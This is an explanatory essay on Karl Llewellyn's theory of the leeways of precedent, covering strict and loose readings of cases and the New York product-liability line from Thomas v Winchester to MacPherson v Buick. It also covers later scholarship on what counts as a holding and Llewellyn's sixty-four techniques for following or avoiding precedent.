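# Llewellyn's leeways of precedent: how one body of case law supports several correct readings, and whether choosing among them is bound by law

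## How a past decision binds a later court, and what the realists doubted

The leeways of precedent are the freedom that accepted legal method gives a court in handling earlier decisions. The phrase comes from Karl Llewellyn (1893–1962), an American law professor and a leader of legal realism, a movement of the 1920s and 1930s whose members studied what courts do with legal rules as well as the rules themselves. Llewellyn argued that a trained lawyer can read almost any earlier case in several ways, all correct by the profession's standards, and that these readings often lead to opposite results. A court therefore has to choose among them, and legal theorists still disagree about how far the law governs that choice.

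### What a precedent is

Common law is the law that judges make when they decide cases, as distinct from the statutes that legislatures enact. For example, English judges developed, over centuries of lawsuits, the rule that courts will not enforce a promise for which the other side gives nothing in return. In England and the United States, both common law countries, a trial court first finds out what happened. An appellate court then uses the written record of the trial to decide whether the judge applied the right law. If a jury finds that a driver ran a red light, the appellate court will not usually hear the witnesses again, but it may rule that the trial judge gave the jury the wrong standard of care.

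Most lawsuits create no precedent, because the parties agree on the law and dispute only the facts. A precedent arises when a court has to settle a point of law. In one famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the manufacturer owed her a duty of care although the two had no contract. Lower courts had to apply that ruling to the next person in her position, even if they disagreed with it.

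The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes precedent as having practical authority, not merely theoretical authority. A decision with theoretical authority is good evidence of what the law is, like a careful expert's opinion, and a later judge who found a mistake in it could set it aside. A decision with practical authority helps to make the law what it is, so a later court must follow it even if the earlier court got the law wrong. How strictly a decision binds depends on the rank of the courts. An American federal trial court cannot depart from the decisions of the court of appeals for its region, while most appeal courts follow their own past decisions but can sometimes abandon one, and generally need more than a belief that it was mistaken.

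In *The Bramble Bush*, his introductory lectures for law students, Llewellyn (1930) traced precedent to habit. Solving a problem takes effort, and officials who have solved one do not like to reopen it. Written records preserve their decisions, and lawyers search those records for cases that help their clients. In time, what a court has usually done comes to seem what it ought to do. Llewellyn also approved of following precedent because it lets a new judge borrow the experience of predecessors, lets the public compare a biased judge's rulings with past practice, and lets people plan around decisions they can foresee. "To know the law is helpful, even when the law is bad," he wrote. But he admitted that a strong judge may inherit a weak one's mistakes, and that a good rule may outlive the conditions that made it good.

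The only part of a decision that binds is the holding (English writers say *ratio decidendi*), the proposition of law on which the result rests. A dictum is a remark that the court did not need for the result. If a judge in the ginger beer case had added a view on landlords and rotten staircases, that would have been dictum. The line is often hard to draw, since judges seldom label their holdings, and later courts do not treat the wording as binding even when a court states its holding expressly. The bottle of ginger beer can be described as a drink, a consumable, an article for human use, or a thing that can injure people if someone makes it carelessly, and each description yields a different rule. A careful reader of the whole judgment can usually find support for one level of generality over the others, but not always.

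A court may be able to avoid applying a precedent by distinguishing it, which means finding that the new case differs in a way that matters. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trustee wrongly gives away trust property, and a court orders the recipient, who paid nothing, to return it. If the recipient in a later case has already pledged the property as security for a loan, the court may let her keep it because she relied on the gift, and the earlier decision still stands. Overruling is more drastic, because the court declares the earlier decision wrong and ends its binding force. Had the Lords later overruled the ginger beer decision, the next sick customer would again have needed a contract to sue. A lower court cannot overrule a higher one, so it must either follow a binding precedent or distinguish it. Any two cases differ in some respect, so someone has to decide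 which differences matter.

### The single correct answer

All of this could still, in principle, produce one right answer to every dispute, and an influential school of American lawyers thought that it did. Christopher Columbus Langdell, dean of Harvard Law School from 1870, taught law as a science. Covell (2000) writes in *Karl N. Llewellyn, American Legal Realism, and the Steadying Factors* that Langdell's students were to extract general principles from the reported cases and apply them by logic to new disputes, and that everything they needed was in the law books. Etchemendy (2021), in *Legal Realism and Legal Reality*, uses the name Legal Orthodoxy for the belief that judges do not make law, that the law has no gaps, and that legal reasoning alone can determine the answers to legal questions. This belief is usually called formalism, which the philosopher Brian Leiter (2010), in *Legal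 Formalism and Legal Realism*, defines as the view that the legitimate legal reasons open to a judge justify exactly one outcome, whether in all cases or in some important range of them.

In *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons*, Llewellyn (1950) wrote that many lawyers believe the cases themselves, plus the correct rules for handling them, supply a single correct answer to a disputed question. He considered this belief the major defect in the American system of precedent. In his view, the correct answers available to a court are really "two, three, or ten".

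Llewellyn's evidence was the ordinary language of judicial opinions. A court may correctly declare that a rule is too well settled to disturb, and then apply it to a wholly new kind of situation. It may just as correctly decline to apply the rule because nobody has ever extended it to such a situation. The rules themselves are also less fixed than lawyers pretend. *The Rule of Law in Our Case-Law of Contract* (Llewellyn, 1938) cites *Jones v. Just*, a leading English decision of 1868 on the sale of goods, in which a single opinion states "the rule" in at least four versions with widely different implications. Llewellyn objected to the complaint that judges who use this freedom are twisting the precedents, because it assumes that each precedent had one meaning to begin with.

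In the abstract of a later essay, *How to Cabin the Realist Indeterminacy Thesis* (2024), posted on his blog, Leiter Reports, Leiter bases the realist argument on the existence of equally legitimate but conflicting ways of interpreting valid sources of law. He means legitimacy in a sociological sense, so a way of reading counts if lawyers and judges in fact accept it. The argument therefore needs no theory that words lack meaning, and it does not imply that judges can do as they please, because it gives no support to a reading that the profession would laugh at. Leiter also uses the point to explain why the uncertainty is mostly confined to appeals. This fits the incentives, since people seldom pay to appeal a point on which every lawyer agrees.

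Llewellyn never held that rules have no effect on judges. In a 1931 passage quoted in *Legal Realism and ‘Working’ Rules* (2022), he wrote that he could not understand colleagues who seemed to think orthodox rules had only a negligible influence. According to the same article, he accepted in later work that some rules guide judges and narrow the range of possible decisions. Priel (2025) likewise disputes the common account that the realists thought legal materials leave judges free to decide almost any way they want.

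If the authorities support more than one result, something else has to settle which one a court reaches, and the realists disagreed about what. Llewellyn looked to the traditions of a court, the temperament of its judges, and their sense of what the situation called for. Jerome Frank, a realist who later became a federal judge, thought other realists paid too much attention to the higher courts. According to Covell, Frank believed that rules were a smaller part of the trouble than the work of trial courts, where judges and juries establish the facts.

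### Llewellyn's changing emphasis

Llewellyn grew up in Brooklyn and studied at Yale. He taught there from 1922, at Columbia from 1925 to 1951, and at Chicago until his death. Besides writing legal theory, he specialized in commercial law and was chief reporter, in effect the lead drafter, of the Uniform Commercial Code. American states adopted this model statute to govern sales and other business dealings.

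*The Bramble Bush* grew out of Llewellyn's lectures to the students who entered Columbia in 1929. He told them that lawyers use two opposed doctrines of precedent, one to narrow unwelcome cases and the other to make the most of welcome ones. Until they understood this, he said, they would not appreciate "how little, in detail, you can predict out of the rules alone". He asked them to imagine an English court whose judges all agree on who should win but disagree on the rule that explains the result. His Leipzig lectures on American case law appeared in German in 1933, for readers whose own law came mainly from codes. An English translation, *The Case Law System in America*, was not published until 1989.

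Llewellyn's 1950 article in the *Vanderbilt Law Review* is best known for its list of canons, the conventional maxims for reading statutes, each paired with an opposite, but it opens with case law. Llewellyn had read the opinions that one good state court issued on a single day and counted 26 ways of handling its own precedents, often three to six in one opinion. He regarded all 26 as correct, along with a dozen more that the court had not needed that day.

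In *The Common Law Tradition: Deciding Appeals* (1960), his last major book, Llewellyn took up a different worry. He believed lawyers had lost confidence in the appellate courts and no longer thought anyone could predict their decisions. According to Becht's *A Study of "The Common Law Tradition"* (1962), Llewellyn held that nothing in the courts' daily work justified this despair. He described fourteen "steadying factors" that make appellate decisions regular, including legal doctrine, the fixed record from the trial court, and the pressure that judicial office puts on a judge. He also listed 64 techniques for dealing with a precedent and called the list incomplete.

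Covell reads the book as a "substantial retreat" from the radicalism of the 1930s, and there is some truth in this. The young Llewellyn warned students how little the rules would tell them, but he later reassured practicing lawyers that they could forecast a good deal. *Legal Realism and ‘Working’ Rules* notes that by 1960 he was describing a considerable share of appeals as "foredoomed", with an outcome all but certain before argument. But he had already offered similar reassurance in the 1950 article, where he estimated that in about six appeals out of ten the court sees the sense of the situation so clearly that lining up the authorities is nearly automatic. As he grew more confident, his list of techniques also grew, from the two doctrines of 1930 to the 64 entries of 1960. He classed some of the 64 as illegitimate ways of avoiding a precedent, but the list still described far more room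 than the two doctrines had, so his confidence cannot have come from finding that courts had less room than he once thought.

### Exclusion, predictability and answerability

The puzzle clears up once we choose a definite meaning for "constrained", which has at least three. Suppose that, soon after the ginger beer decision, a careless factory lets acid into a batch of shampoo. A customer who bought a bottle from a shop is burned and sues the factory.

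Exclusion means that the law rules some answers out. A trial court cannot tell the customer that manufacturers never owe a duty to people they have no contract with, because the ginger beer decision rules that out. But the court may still be able to limit the decision to food and drink, or to extend it to every article for human use. When Llewellyn spoke of two, three or ten correct answers, he meant that the precedents rule out some answers and usually leave more than one.

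Predictability, which Llewellyn called reckonability, means that a skilled observer can foresee the choice. Most lawyers might feel sure that the court will side with the shampoo customer, since it is hard to think of a good reason to protect people who drink a product but not people who wash with one. Their confidence does not make the narrow reading incorrect. Llewellyn made this distinction in the 1938 article, where he called the correct possibilities of case law "hydra-headed" even in the most settled field and said that the probabilities "move within a much narrower range". His later optimism was about the probabilities, so it is consistent with a growing list of possibilities. However, predictability does not prove that a choice is lawful, since a judge who always rules for landlords is also easy to predict.

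Answerability means having to justify a choice to someone with the power to reverse it. The trial judge in the shampoo case must give reasons, which an appellate court may reject, even if nobody could have foreseen the ruling and the precedents left both readings open. Supreme court judges have no court above them. Llewellyn maintained that the traditions of right conduct in judicial office limit judges as severely as the precedents do. He may well be right, but judges enforce those traditions on themselves, so the traditions give nobody else the power to correct them.

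The same question now arises outside the courts, because legal scholars have proposed building law-following AI agents, which would refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means. Such an agent will meet cases that careful lawyers can read in more than one accepted way, and an instruction to obey the law does not determine which reading it should act on. The agent may also act on its choice before any court or supervisor has reviewed it.

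## Strict and loose readings of a single case

Llewellyn called the doctrine that courts apply to unwelcome precedents the strict view, and the one they apply to welcome precedents the loose view. In *The Bramble Bush*, he argued that both are proper, that good courts use both, and that they contradict each other.

### How each doctrine works

A strict reader starts from the rule on which the earlier court said it was resting its decision, which is ordinarily the rule of the case. But lawyers also accept that a judge has no power to decide a question that is not before the court. So the strict reader looks behind the opinion to the facts of the dispute and the procedural question the court had to answer. If the announced rule is broader than these, the reader argues that it covers only those facts and that question. For example, a court deciding a dog bite case might announce that owners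 must pay for harm done by their animals. A strict reader would reply that the dispute involved only a dog, so the holding applies only to dogs.

On the strictest reading, a court confines a case "to its particular facts". Llewellyn joked that the rule then holds only for "redheaded Walpoles in pale magenta Buick cars". Such facts will never recur, so the court has in effect overruled the case, and only a convention of politeness stops it from saying so. English judges have done the same. In *Precedent in English Law*, a lecture he gave as a UK Supreme Court justice, Leggatt (2024) recalls how Lord Denning dealt with a House of Lords decision about a paint shop. Denning said that the decision might bind if there was another such paint shop anywhere, but that it bound nobody on anything else.

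Loose reading takes less effort. The reader looks for any point on which the earlier court chose to rest its decision, or on which it ruled after hearing argument, and treats the court's statement on that point as law, no matter how broad it was or how little the facts called for it. In the dog bite case, a loose reader would quote the sentence about animals against the owner of an escaped bull. Lawyers and judges often treat dicta the same way, and at the extreme they argue from sentences in old opinions without regard to the disputes that produced them.

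Llewellyn considered both doctrines legitimate because the most respected courts used both. A judge might narrow half of the older cases and build on the other half in the same opinion. In Llewellyn's view, only the strict doctrine was considered orthodox because narrowing a case takes analysis, so lawyers had discussed the technique more. He added that the able people who wrote the books admired work that only able people could do.

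Llewellyn called the doctrine of precedent "two-headed" because the strict and loose views, applied at the same time to the same case, give contradictory answers about what it decided. He thought this was good, since it lets courts escape old mistakes and still use every good idea in the old opinions. Strict reading is hard, so a skilled judge can avoid a precedent that would bind an unskilled one. Llewellyn welcomed this strange consequence, and it may be a sensible way to distribute freedom among judges, but it means that how far a precedent binds depends partly on who is reading it.

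Llewellyn advised students to read every case twice. On the first reading, the student writes down the court's stated ground in nearly its own words to find the case's maximum value, the most that a friendly court could fairly make of it. Well-considered dicta can be added as slightly weaker authority. On the second, the student looks for the narrowest issue to find the minimum value, which even a hostile court could not get around. Whichever value a later court chose would be "respectable, traditionally sound, dogmatically correct".

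Twenty years later, in *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision*, Llewellyn (1950) restated the two doctrines in more technical terms and called both impeccable. Under the strict doctrine, a case has authority only for what was absolutely necessary to support the judgment. If a court gave three independent reasons for its result, a later court can dismiss any one of them as unnecessary, because the other two would have been enough. Under the loose doctrine, the rule the court relied on also governs cases with plainly different facts, as long as the reason for the rule covers them. A later court may even find in a case a rule that the earlier opinion never stated, on the ground that the case "necessarily decided" it.

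### From a jar of poison to a car wheel

A line of New York cases about dangerous goods shows what these techniques can do. The background is the English case *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842). A mail coach broke down and lamed its driver, who sued the man responsible for supplying the coach. The driver lost because the supplier's contract was with the Postmaster General, not with the driver. American courts adopted the rule, which the ginger beer drinker also had to get past ninety years after *Winterbottom*.

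In 1852 New York's highest court had to apply it to a poisoning. Mary Ann Thomas's doctor prescribed extract of dandelion, but the jar her husband bought from the local druggist contained belladonna, a deadly poison, and she nearly died. A dealer named Winchester had put the wrong label on the jar and sold it to a second dealer, who sold it to the druggist. In *Thomas v Winchester*, Chief Judge Ruggles held that Winchester had to pay although he had no contract with the Thomases. His negligence had "put human life in imminent danger", and it was unlikely to hurt his own customer, who bought the jar to resell it. Ruggles compared Winchester to someone who hands a loaded gun to a child.

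Ruggles also accepted the English rule. In his example, A carelessly builds a wagon and sells it to B, who sells it to C, who hires it out to D. If the wagon overturns, D cannot sue A. Ruggles thought that this kind of carelessness was not imminently dangerous to life. One judge, Gardiner, agreed with the result for a much narrower reason: a statute made it a crime to sell belladonna without a poison label.

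On a strict reading, *Thomas* holds that a drug dealer who markets a poison labeled as a harmless medicine is liable to the patient who takes it. This reading does not cover machines or buildings, because the dispute involved neither. On a loose reading, *Thomas* holds that anyone whose carelessness puts life in imminent danger owes a duty to the people likely to be hurt. The court chose to base its decision on this ground.

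The two sides switch readings when they come to the wagon illustration, which was dictum because the case did not involve a wagon. An injured passenger's lawyer would read *Thomas* loosely for its principle about danger and strictly to dismiss the illustration. The wagon maker's lawyer would read the principle strictly, limiting it to poisons, and the illustration loosely, quoting it as settled law. Each side therefore needs both doctrines to argue from this one case.

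New York's courts then spent six decades deciding which other objects were like the mislabeled poison. In 1870 the maker of a defective balance wheel for a circular saw escaped liability to a man who had leased the machine. The maker of a steam boiler that exploded also escaped liability. But in 1882, in *Devlin v. Smith*, the court ruled for the widow of a painter who had fallen ninety feet from a scaffold inside a courthouse dome. The builder, whose contract was with the painter's employer, had nailed a support that workers customarily lashed with ropes.

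About twenty-five years later the court ruled for a servant who had lost an eye when a bottle of carbonated water burst, and soon afterwards for people hurt by an exploding coffee urn. The bottle case had loosened the test. *Reason and Precedent in the Law* points out that only five of the seventy-five bottles a physicist tested exploded. That rate made the bottles dangerous, but it did not make an injury "almost inevitable", which is how Ruggles had described the danger from the poison.

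In 1916 the same court decided *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*. Donald MacPherson had bought a new Buick from a dealer. A wheel made of defective wood collapsed and threw him out of the car. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it. Cardozo (1916) wrote the opinion that made Buick liable, and only Chief Judge Bartlett dissented.

Cardozo read *Thomas* loosely and used the later cases to enlarge it. Buick had argued that the exception covered only things like poisons and explosives, whose normal function is to injure. Cardozo answered that the court had already held the makers of a scaffold and a coffee urn liable, though such things are dangerous only if badly made. He wrote that if those decisions had extended the rule of *Thomas*, "this court is committed to the extension". He concluded that a manufacturer must take care in making anything that is reasonably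 certain to endanger life if negligently made, when the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without new tests.

Cardozo read the cases against him strictly. He wrote that the boiler decision "must be confined to its special facts". He doubted that the saw wheel had posed an imminent danger, because it had lasted five years before it broke. He noted that the defendant in *Winterbottom* had not manufactured the coach and that the English court had ruled on the pleadings, before any trial of the facts. His only answer to the wagon example in *Thomas* was that some of the illustrations there "might be rejected to-day".

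Bartlett read *Thomas* as adopting the rule that a seller is liable only to the immediate buyer, with an exception for articles that are dangerous in ordinary use, and he quoted the wagon passage at length. He reasoned that the scaffold in *Devlin* fell within the exception because the judge who wrote that opinion had applied the principle of *Thomas*, and so must have thought a scaffold inherently dangerous. Pressurized bottles and steam-driven urns also fell within it. A car wheel did not, because at eight miles an hour a bad wheel on a car was no more dangerous than one on a horse-drawn carriage. He thought the legislature should change the law if it was out of date.

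Asking the judges who wrote the precedents would not have settled the matter, because they disagreed. Bartlett, who dissented, had written the bottle opinion, and Judge Hiscock, who joined Cardozo, had written the coffee urn opinion.

The disagreement between Cardozo and Bartlett does not fit Llewellyn's two doctrines exactly. According to *Reason and Precedent in the Law*, Cardozo concentrated on the facts and outcomes of the earlier cases rather than on the judges' arguments. In Llewellyn's scheme, a reader looks behind a court's words to narrow a case, but Cardozo looked behind the words of *Devlin* and found a wider rule, while Bartlett relied on those words and found a narrower one. Leiter Reports' *Realism about Precedent* (2022) offers a more exact distinction between the reasons a court gave and the reasons that later lawyers can impute to it from the result. Either kind can be broad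 or narrow. So "strict" and "loose" describe a reader's aim better than they describe a fixed method, which may be why Llewellyn's later list of techniques grew so long.

Cardozo's reading won and became part of the foundation of modern product liability law. Columbia Magazine's *How a Broken Wheel Led to the Birth of Modern Product-Liability Law* reports Llewellyn's remark that, on the facts alone, the decision was unfair to Buick. The supplier had painted the wheel, which hid the bad wood, and MacPherson had spent a year hauling heavy stones in the car. But Llewellyn thought the decision was a perfect response to the type of situation, in which factories sold goods through dealers to strangers. Other judges in turn read *MacPherson* as a precedent, and *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026) describes how New York's intermediate appellate courts both helped and hindered its development.

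### Counting the possible rules

Julius Stone, who taught law in Sydney, explained why a single case can support many rules. *The Dynamic Model of the Judicial Process* (Samek, 1964) reports his example of a case with nine distinguishable facts, any combination of which might be the basis of the decision. Nine facts have 511 possible combinations. Stone added that a lawyer can usually state each fact at several levels of generality, which multiplies the possibilities.

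*Thomas* makes the point with smaller numbers. Here are four of its facts, each described at three levels.

| Fact | Narrow | Wider | Widest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thing | Belladonna | Any poison | Anything that endangers life if someone is careless with it |
| The defendant | A drug dealer | Any dealer | Anyone who supplies things for others to use |
| The carelessness | Labeling a jar as dandelion | Any false label | Any lack of care |
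| The victim | A patient taking a prescribed medicine | Anyone who uses the thing | Anyone likely to be hurt by it |

A rule needs one description from each row. The thing, the defendant, the carelessness and the victim each have three descriptions, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 candidate rules. The narrowest protects only patients who take belladonna because a drug dealer labeled it as dandelion, and it is as useless as the rule about the Walpoles. The widest is close to what Cardozo held in *MacPherson*.

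A real court has fewer than 81 plausible rules to choose from. Nobody would seriously propose a rule that covers dealers who mislabel belladonna but not dealers who mislabel arsenic. Later cases narrow the choice further. A rule that explains both *Thomas* and *Devlin* must use the widest description in each of the first three rows, because a scaffold is not a poison, its builder is not a dealer and he did not mislabel anything. The painter was using the scaffold, so either of the two wider descriptions of the victim fits, which leaves two of the 81 rules.

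But the court could treat *Devlin* as a separate exception for scaffolds and leave *Thomas* as narrow as before, instead of looking for one rule. The three levels in the table are also not the only possible ones. Bartlett's category, articles that are dangerous in ordinary use, is not in the table, and it covers the poison, the scaffold, the bottle and the urn just as well as Cardozo's description. The exploded boiler fits neither description comfortably, since a boiler resembles an urn but its maker won. Cardozo confined that decision to its facts, and Bartlett did not mention it. Samek notes that the levels do not even have a fixed order, since a rule about dead snails can be narrower or wider than a rule about noxious matter, depending on the purpose of the classification.

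The best-known attempt to limit this variety came from Arthur Goodhart, an Oxford law professor. Under his test for what a case decides, the reader finds the facts that the judge treated as material, meaning those that made a difference, and then the decision that the judge based on them. The earlier judge, not the later court, therefore determines which facts matter. In *Thomas*, for example, Ruggles said that the result would have been the same if Winchester had given the belladonna away. Payment was therefore immaterial, and a later court that follows Goodhart cannot limit the case to poisons that somebody paid for.

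Goodhart's test identifies the material facts but does not settle how to describe them. Ruggles described the same act both as the sale of belladonna under a false label and as negligence that put human life in imminent danger. The act was plainly material, but knowing that does not help in choosing between a rule about poisons and a rule about dangers to life, which was the choice that Cardozo and Bartlett faced.

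Stone went further, arguing that even if a reader could find the right level of generality, the rule would bind only later cases that matched the earlier one in every respect, and so would bind almost none. This is too strong. If the material fact in *Thomas* was the sale of a falsely labeled poison, the rule clearly covers a case about mislabeled arsenic, even though the poison is different. Stone's argument is stronger for cases with some new feature, because the later court must then decide whether that feature matters more than the similarities.

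Some holdings leave almost no room for different readings. In one of Samek's examples, the House of Lords ruled that the National Anti-Vivisection Society was not a charitable body under a particular section of the Income Tax Act 1918. Because the ruling concerns one society and one section, there is no level of generality to argue over. Samek conceded this but added that only foolish or ill-advised people would litigate such a point again.

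### American courts' definitions of a holding

The choice between strict and loose readings may matter more because courts don't agree on what a holding is. Most American courts ask whether a statement was necessary for the outcome, but *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (Tyler 2020) shows that the US Supreme Court has recently used "necessary" in four different senses.

His main illustration is an imaginary law against vehicles in the park. A court clears a woman who rode her tricycle there, reasoning that human-powered objects are not vehicles. Later the police arrest a man on a bicycle.

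- If the holding is only that the outcome follows from the facts, the case protects tricycles. The later court can convict the cyclist as long as it finds a reason that would still clear the tricycle, such as its lower top speed.
- If the holding is the court's main reason, it covers everything that is human-powered, and the cyclist goes free.
- If the holding is any proposition without which the result would have changed, the cyclist also goes free, but supporting reasons that the court could have dropped do not count.
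- If the holding is any step on the court's route to the result, it can include points on which the winning side lost.

The last sense was at issue in the Supreme Court's 2012 decision on health insurance. Chief Justice Roberts first concluded that Congress could not use its power over interstate commerce to make people buy insurance, and then upheld the penalty for going uninsured as a tax. Justice Ginsburg thought the first conclusion was unnecessary, since the law survived anyway. Roberts replied that he had needed to consider the tax question only because the commerce argument had failed.

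The two ends of Tyler's list resemble Llewellyn's strict and loose doctrines, and Tyler found courts switching between definitions from one case to the next. A federal Ninth Circuit judge told him that colleagues used to take a broad view of an earlier decision's holding if they thought the decision was right, and call the relevant part dicta if they disliked it. Llewellyn had told his students much the same thing ninety years earlier.

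Courts in Arizona, Illinois, Maryland and Minnesota, and now the Ninth Circuit, use a wider definition, under which a holding is any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case, whether or not the result depended on it. Tyler tested whether this definition changed how judges behave. He and two law students classified 408 Ninth Circuit decisions from 1993 to 2013 that dealt with a dispute over holding and dictum. After 2001, when some judges first proposed the new definition, the probability that the court would follow the earlier statement rose by 19 percentage points, even after Tyler controlled for the judges' ideology. Two comparison courts that kept the old definition showed no significant change.

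Tyler acknowledges that the study includes only opinions that mention the distinction, and that the judges who adopted the new definition were also the ones applying it, so both changes may reflect a growing respect for precedent. Still, the study is evidence that rules about how to read cases can reduce judges' leeway. Judges seem to have regained some of that leeway, because they also began to distinguish earlier cases more often. One judge told Tyler that the new definition had not really constrained her.

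### Whether the two readings conflict

Llewellyn called the strict and loose doctrines contradictory, but his own advice to students suggests that they may not be. He told them to look for a case's maximum value, the most that a later court may use it to support, and its minimum value, what every later court must respect. A case can have both. On this view, *Thomas* required liability for mislabeled poison and permitted, but did not require, liability for a car wheel. Cardozo and Bartlett were then arguing about whether to use that permission.

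According to the abstract on Leiter Reports (2024), Green suggested that the realists treated most legal sources as permissive, meaning that a judge may rely on them but does not have to. This interpretation helps explain why a lawyer preparing a case can write down both a maximum and a minimum reading of the same precedent without contradicting herself.

However, it does not match what the judges wrote. Under the loose doctrine as Llewellyn stated it in 1950, a rule covers distinguishable cases "with full authority", which is a claim about duty. Cardozo wrote that the court was committed to the extended rule. Bartlett wrote that he did not see how the court could rule for MacPherson without overruling its own statements. Each thought the precedents required his result, and they could not both have been right about that.

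Appellate judges may exaggerate by calling something a duty when it is only an option they like. Whether it is a duty or an option still matters to the courts below them. Suppose a New York trial judge in 1890 thinks that manufacturers should answer only to their customers, and must decide a case about a badly made ladder. If the ground that the higher court gave in *Devlin* is binding, the judge may have to rule for the injured person. If only the facts and result are binding, the judge can say that *Devlin* concerned a ninety-foot scaffold and rule for the ladder maker. The judge cannot be both obliged to apply the wider rule and free to ignore it.

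Leggatt sees the same tension in English law today. Using labels from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, he contrasts precedent as edict, where the earlier judge's words lay down a rule, with precedent as example, where later courts look for a principle that justifies what the earlier court did. He thinks the two approaches coexist and lawyers mostly get by with a mixture of the two, often without noticing that they are inconsistent.

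So the objection succeeds against part of Llewellyn's claim. A case can be read for both its maximum and its minimum without contradiction, but judges contradict each other when they disagree about which of the two a later court must follow. Even if every precedent were only a minimum duty plus a wider permission, a court would still have to decide how much of the permission to use, and the precedent would not determine the answer.

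## Llewellyn's list of sixty-four ways to handle precedent

The strict and loose doctrines don't cover everything that Cardozo and Bartlett did with the New York cases. In *The Common Law Tradition*, published thirty years after *The Bramble Bush*, Llewellyn (1960) listed sixty-four techniques for handling a precedent. The list fills fifteen pages, and according to Becht, footnotes illustrate every entry. Llewellyn sorted the techniques by what the court does with the earlier decision.

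| What the court does | Group | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the precedent | The precedent controls | 8 |
| | The court abides by it but keeps some choices | 8 |
| | Simpler types of creation | 8 |
| | The court expands it or changes its direction | 8 |
| Avoids the precedent | Legitimate avoidance | 4 |
| | Illegitimate avoidance | 4 |
| | Narrowing | 4 |
| | "Killing" | 4 |
| Moves beyond it | Fresh starts from old materials | 8 |
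| | Enlarging the usual sources or techniques | 8 |

To see how these techniques work, suppose a state's highest court once ordered a hotel to pay a guest after a thief took her suitcase from the lobby.

### Following the precedent

Half of the entries are ways to follow a precedent. In the first sixteen, the precedent either controls the result or leaves the court a few choices. *An Advocate's Toolbox* (Massaron Ross, 2002), a guide for appellate lawyers, quotes many of Llewellyn's entries. A court may announce that a rule is "too firmly established to disturb" and make a second hotel pay for a second suitcase. It may do the same while criticizing the rule, from which lawyers can infer that the rule may not last.

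Other choices concern what the court follows. If the old opinion stated only the facts and the winner, the new court can turn the result into a rule, for example that hotels must pay for property stolen from their public rooms. If the old court gave a reason, perhaps that guests cannot watch their bags while they register, the new court can follow that instead. The rule would cover a bag stolen from the hotel bar, but the reason might not, since someone sitting at a bar can keep a hand on her bag. A court can also turn a habit into a rule. If judges have for years let guests testify to the value of what they lost, and nobody has discussed the point, a court may declare that this is the law.

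The next eight techniques create new law in simple ways. The court may extend the hotel rule to a restaurant cloakroom because the reason for the rule applies there. It may refuse to extend the rule to a car in the hotel parking lot because the reason does not apply to a car that the guest could have locked. It may also infer what Llewellyn called a "negative twin". The old case held that the hotel must pay for a bag in the lobby, and the new court treats it as also holding that a hotel need not pay for a bag left on the sidewalk, although nobody argued that question.

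The last eight ways of following precedent change the law while the official doctrine stays the same. Suppose the old court had said, more broadly than it needed to, that anyone who invites the public in must guard the public's belongings. A later court may apply that sentence to everything its words cover, and so make a football stadium pay for a stolen coat. It may also quote a pure dictum as an authoritative rule. Judges can also use these techniques to keep the law as it is, as Bartlett did when he quoted the wagon illustration from *Thomas v Winchester*, a dictum, as a rule against the injured Buick driver.

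Llewellyn presented extending a precedent as a court's choice. Capps (2026), in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent*, argues that a judge who respects a precedent must treat its holding as true and also adjust her other beliefs to fit it, at least for the purpose of deciding the case. A judge who had always thought that businesses are never liable for a stranger's theft must give up that view if she has to accept that the hotel was liable, and she should now think it more likely that the restaurant is liable too. Capps uses this idea to explain why lawyers argue by analogy from cases whose holdings do not cover the dispute.

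If Capps is right, some of Llewellyn's options are closer to duties, and courts have less freedom than the length of the list suggests. They would still have some, though. Capps uses Bayesian epistemology, which describes how people should revise their degrees of belief when they learn something new, and two people who revise correctly can still disagree if they started with very different beliefs. The hotel case alone may convince one judge that the restaurant must pay, while another may find that conclusion more plausible than before and still reject it.

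The status of a technique also depends on the court using it. In Llewellyn's list, a court follows precedent expansively when it takes a ruling that was unnecessary to an earlier case's outcome and applies it as a principle. But courts such as the Ninth Circuit, which use the wider definition of a holding that Tyler studied, treat many of those rulings as binding. Judges in those courts are only obeying precedent when they apply a binding ruling of this kind, and they break the court's own rule if they dismiss it as unnecessary.

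### Avoiding the precedent

Llewellyn divided the sixteen techniques of avoidance into four groups of four. In legitimate avoidance, the court acknowledges the rule but does not apply it. It may say that it finds "difficulty" in applying the hotel rule to an apartment building that rents some rooms by the week, or that each case must be decided on its own facts. The next landlord cannot tell from either remark what to expect. Llewellyn classed both this group and the illegitimate one as ways of avoiding a precedent without taking "Responsibility to the Future".

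Massaron Ross gives three examples of illegitimate avoidance. A court may rely on a distinction without a difference, for example by refusing to follow the hotel case because the thief took a trunk and not a suitcase. It may misdescribe the facts in the record, for example by calling a woman a visitor when she had paid for a room. Or it may knowingly leave the hotel case out of its opinion.

In all three examples, the opinion misleads its readers about the facts, the court's reason, or what the earlier cases decided. Massaron Ross explains that these techniques let a court avoid a precedent without addressing it or explaining why it should not apply. That fits the last example better than the first, since a court that talks about trunks is offering an explanation. Vagueness cannot be the fault, because Llewellyn accepted courts saying that every case depends on its own facts, which is just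 as vague.

Llewellyn thought deliberate misuse of this kind was probably rare. He argued that it weakened lawyers' confidence in the courts, and that courts no longer needed it because the profession had come to accept open revision and even overruling. He also told courts that modifying or overruling a case was better than distinguishing it unconvincingly.

Schwarz, in *Cases Time Forgot*, argues that judges are sometimes justified in ignoring a controlling precedent, a practice that looks like one of Llewellyn's illegitimate techniques. In the cases he describes, later courts no longer see the value behind the old decision as relevant to the disputes before them. They do not overrule the decision, because that value still matters on the old facts, but the decision stops influencing the rest of the law. A precedent can therefore fade without anyone acting in bad faith. This is a weaker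 excuse when a lawyer has cited the case to the judges, since they could explain in a sentence or two why it no longer matters.

Courts narrow precedents more openly. A court may explain the old case as having a limited reach, perhaps by saying that the judges must have been thinking of guests who had handed their bags to a porter. It may point out that every authority the old court relied on involved a porter. Or it may confine the case to its exact facts, as Cardozo did with the exploding boiler.

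A court that kills a precedent removes its authority. It may overrule the case explicitly, say that a more recent decision means the case is no longer authority, or say that the case misapplied the true principle. A trial judge, who cannot overrule a higher court, has few of these options.

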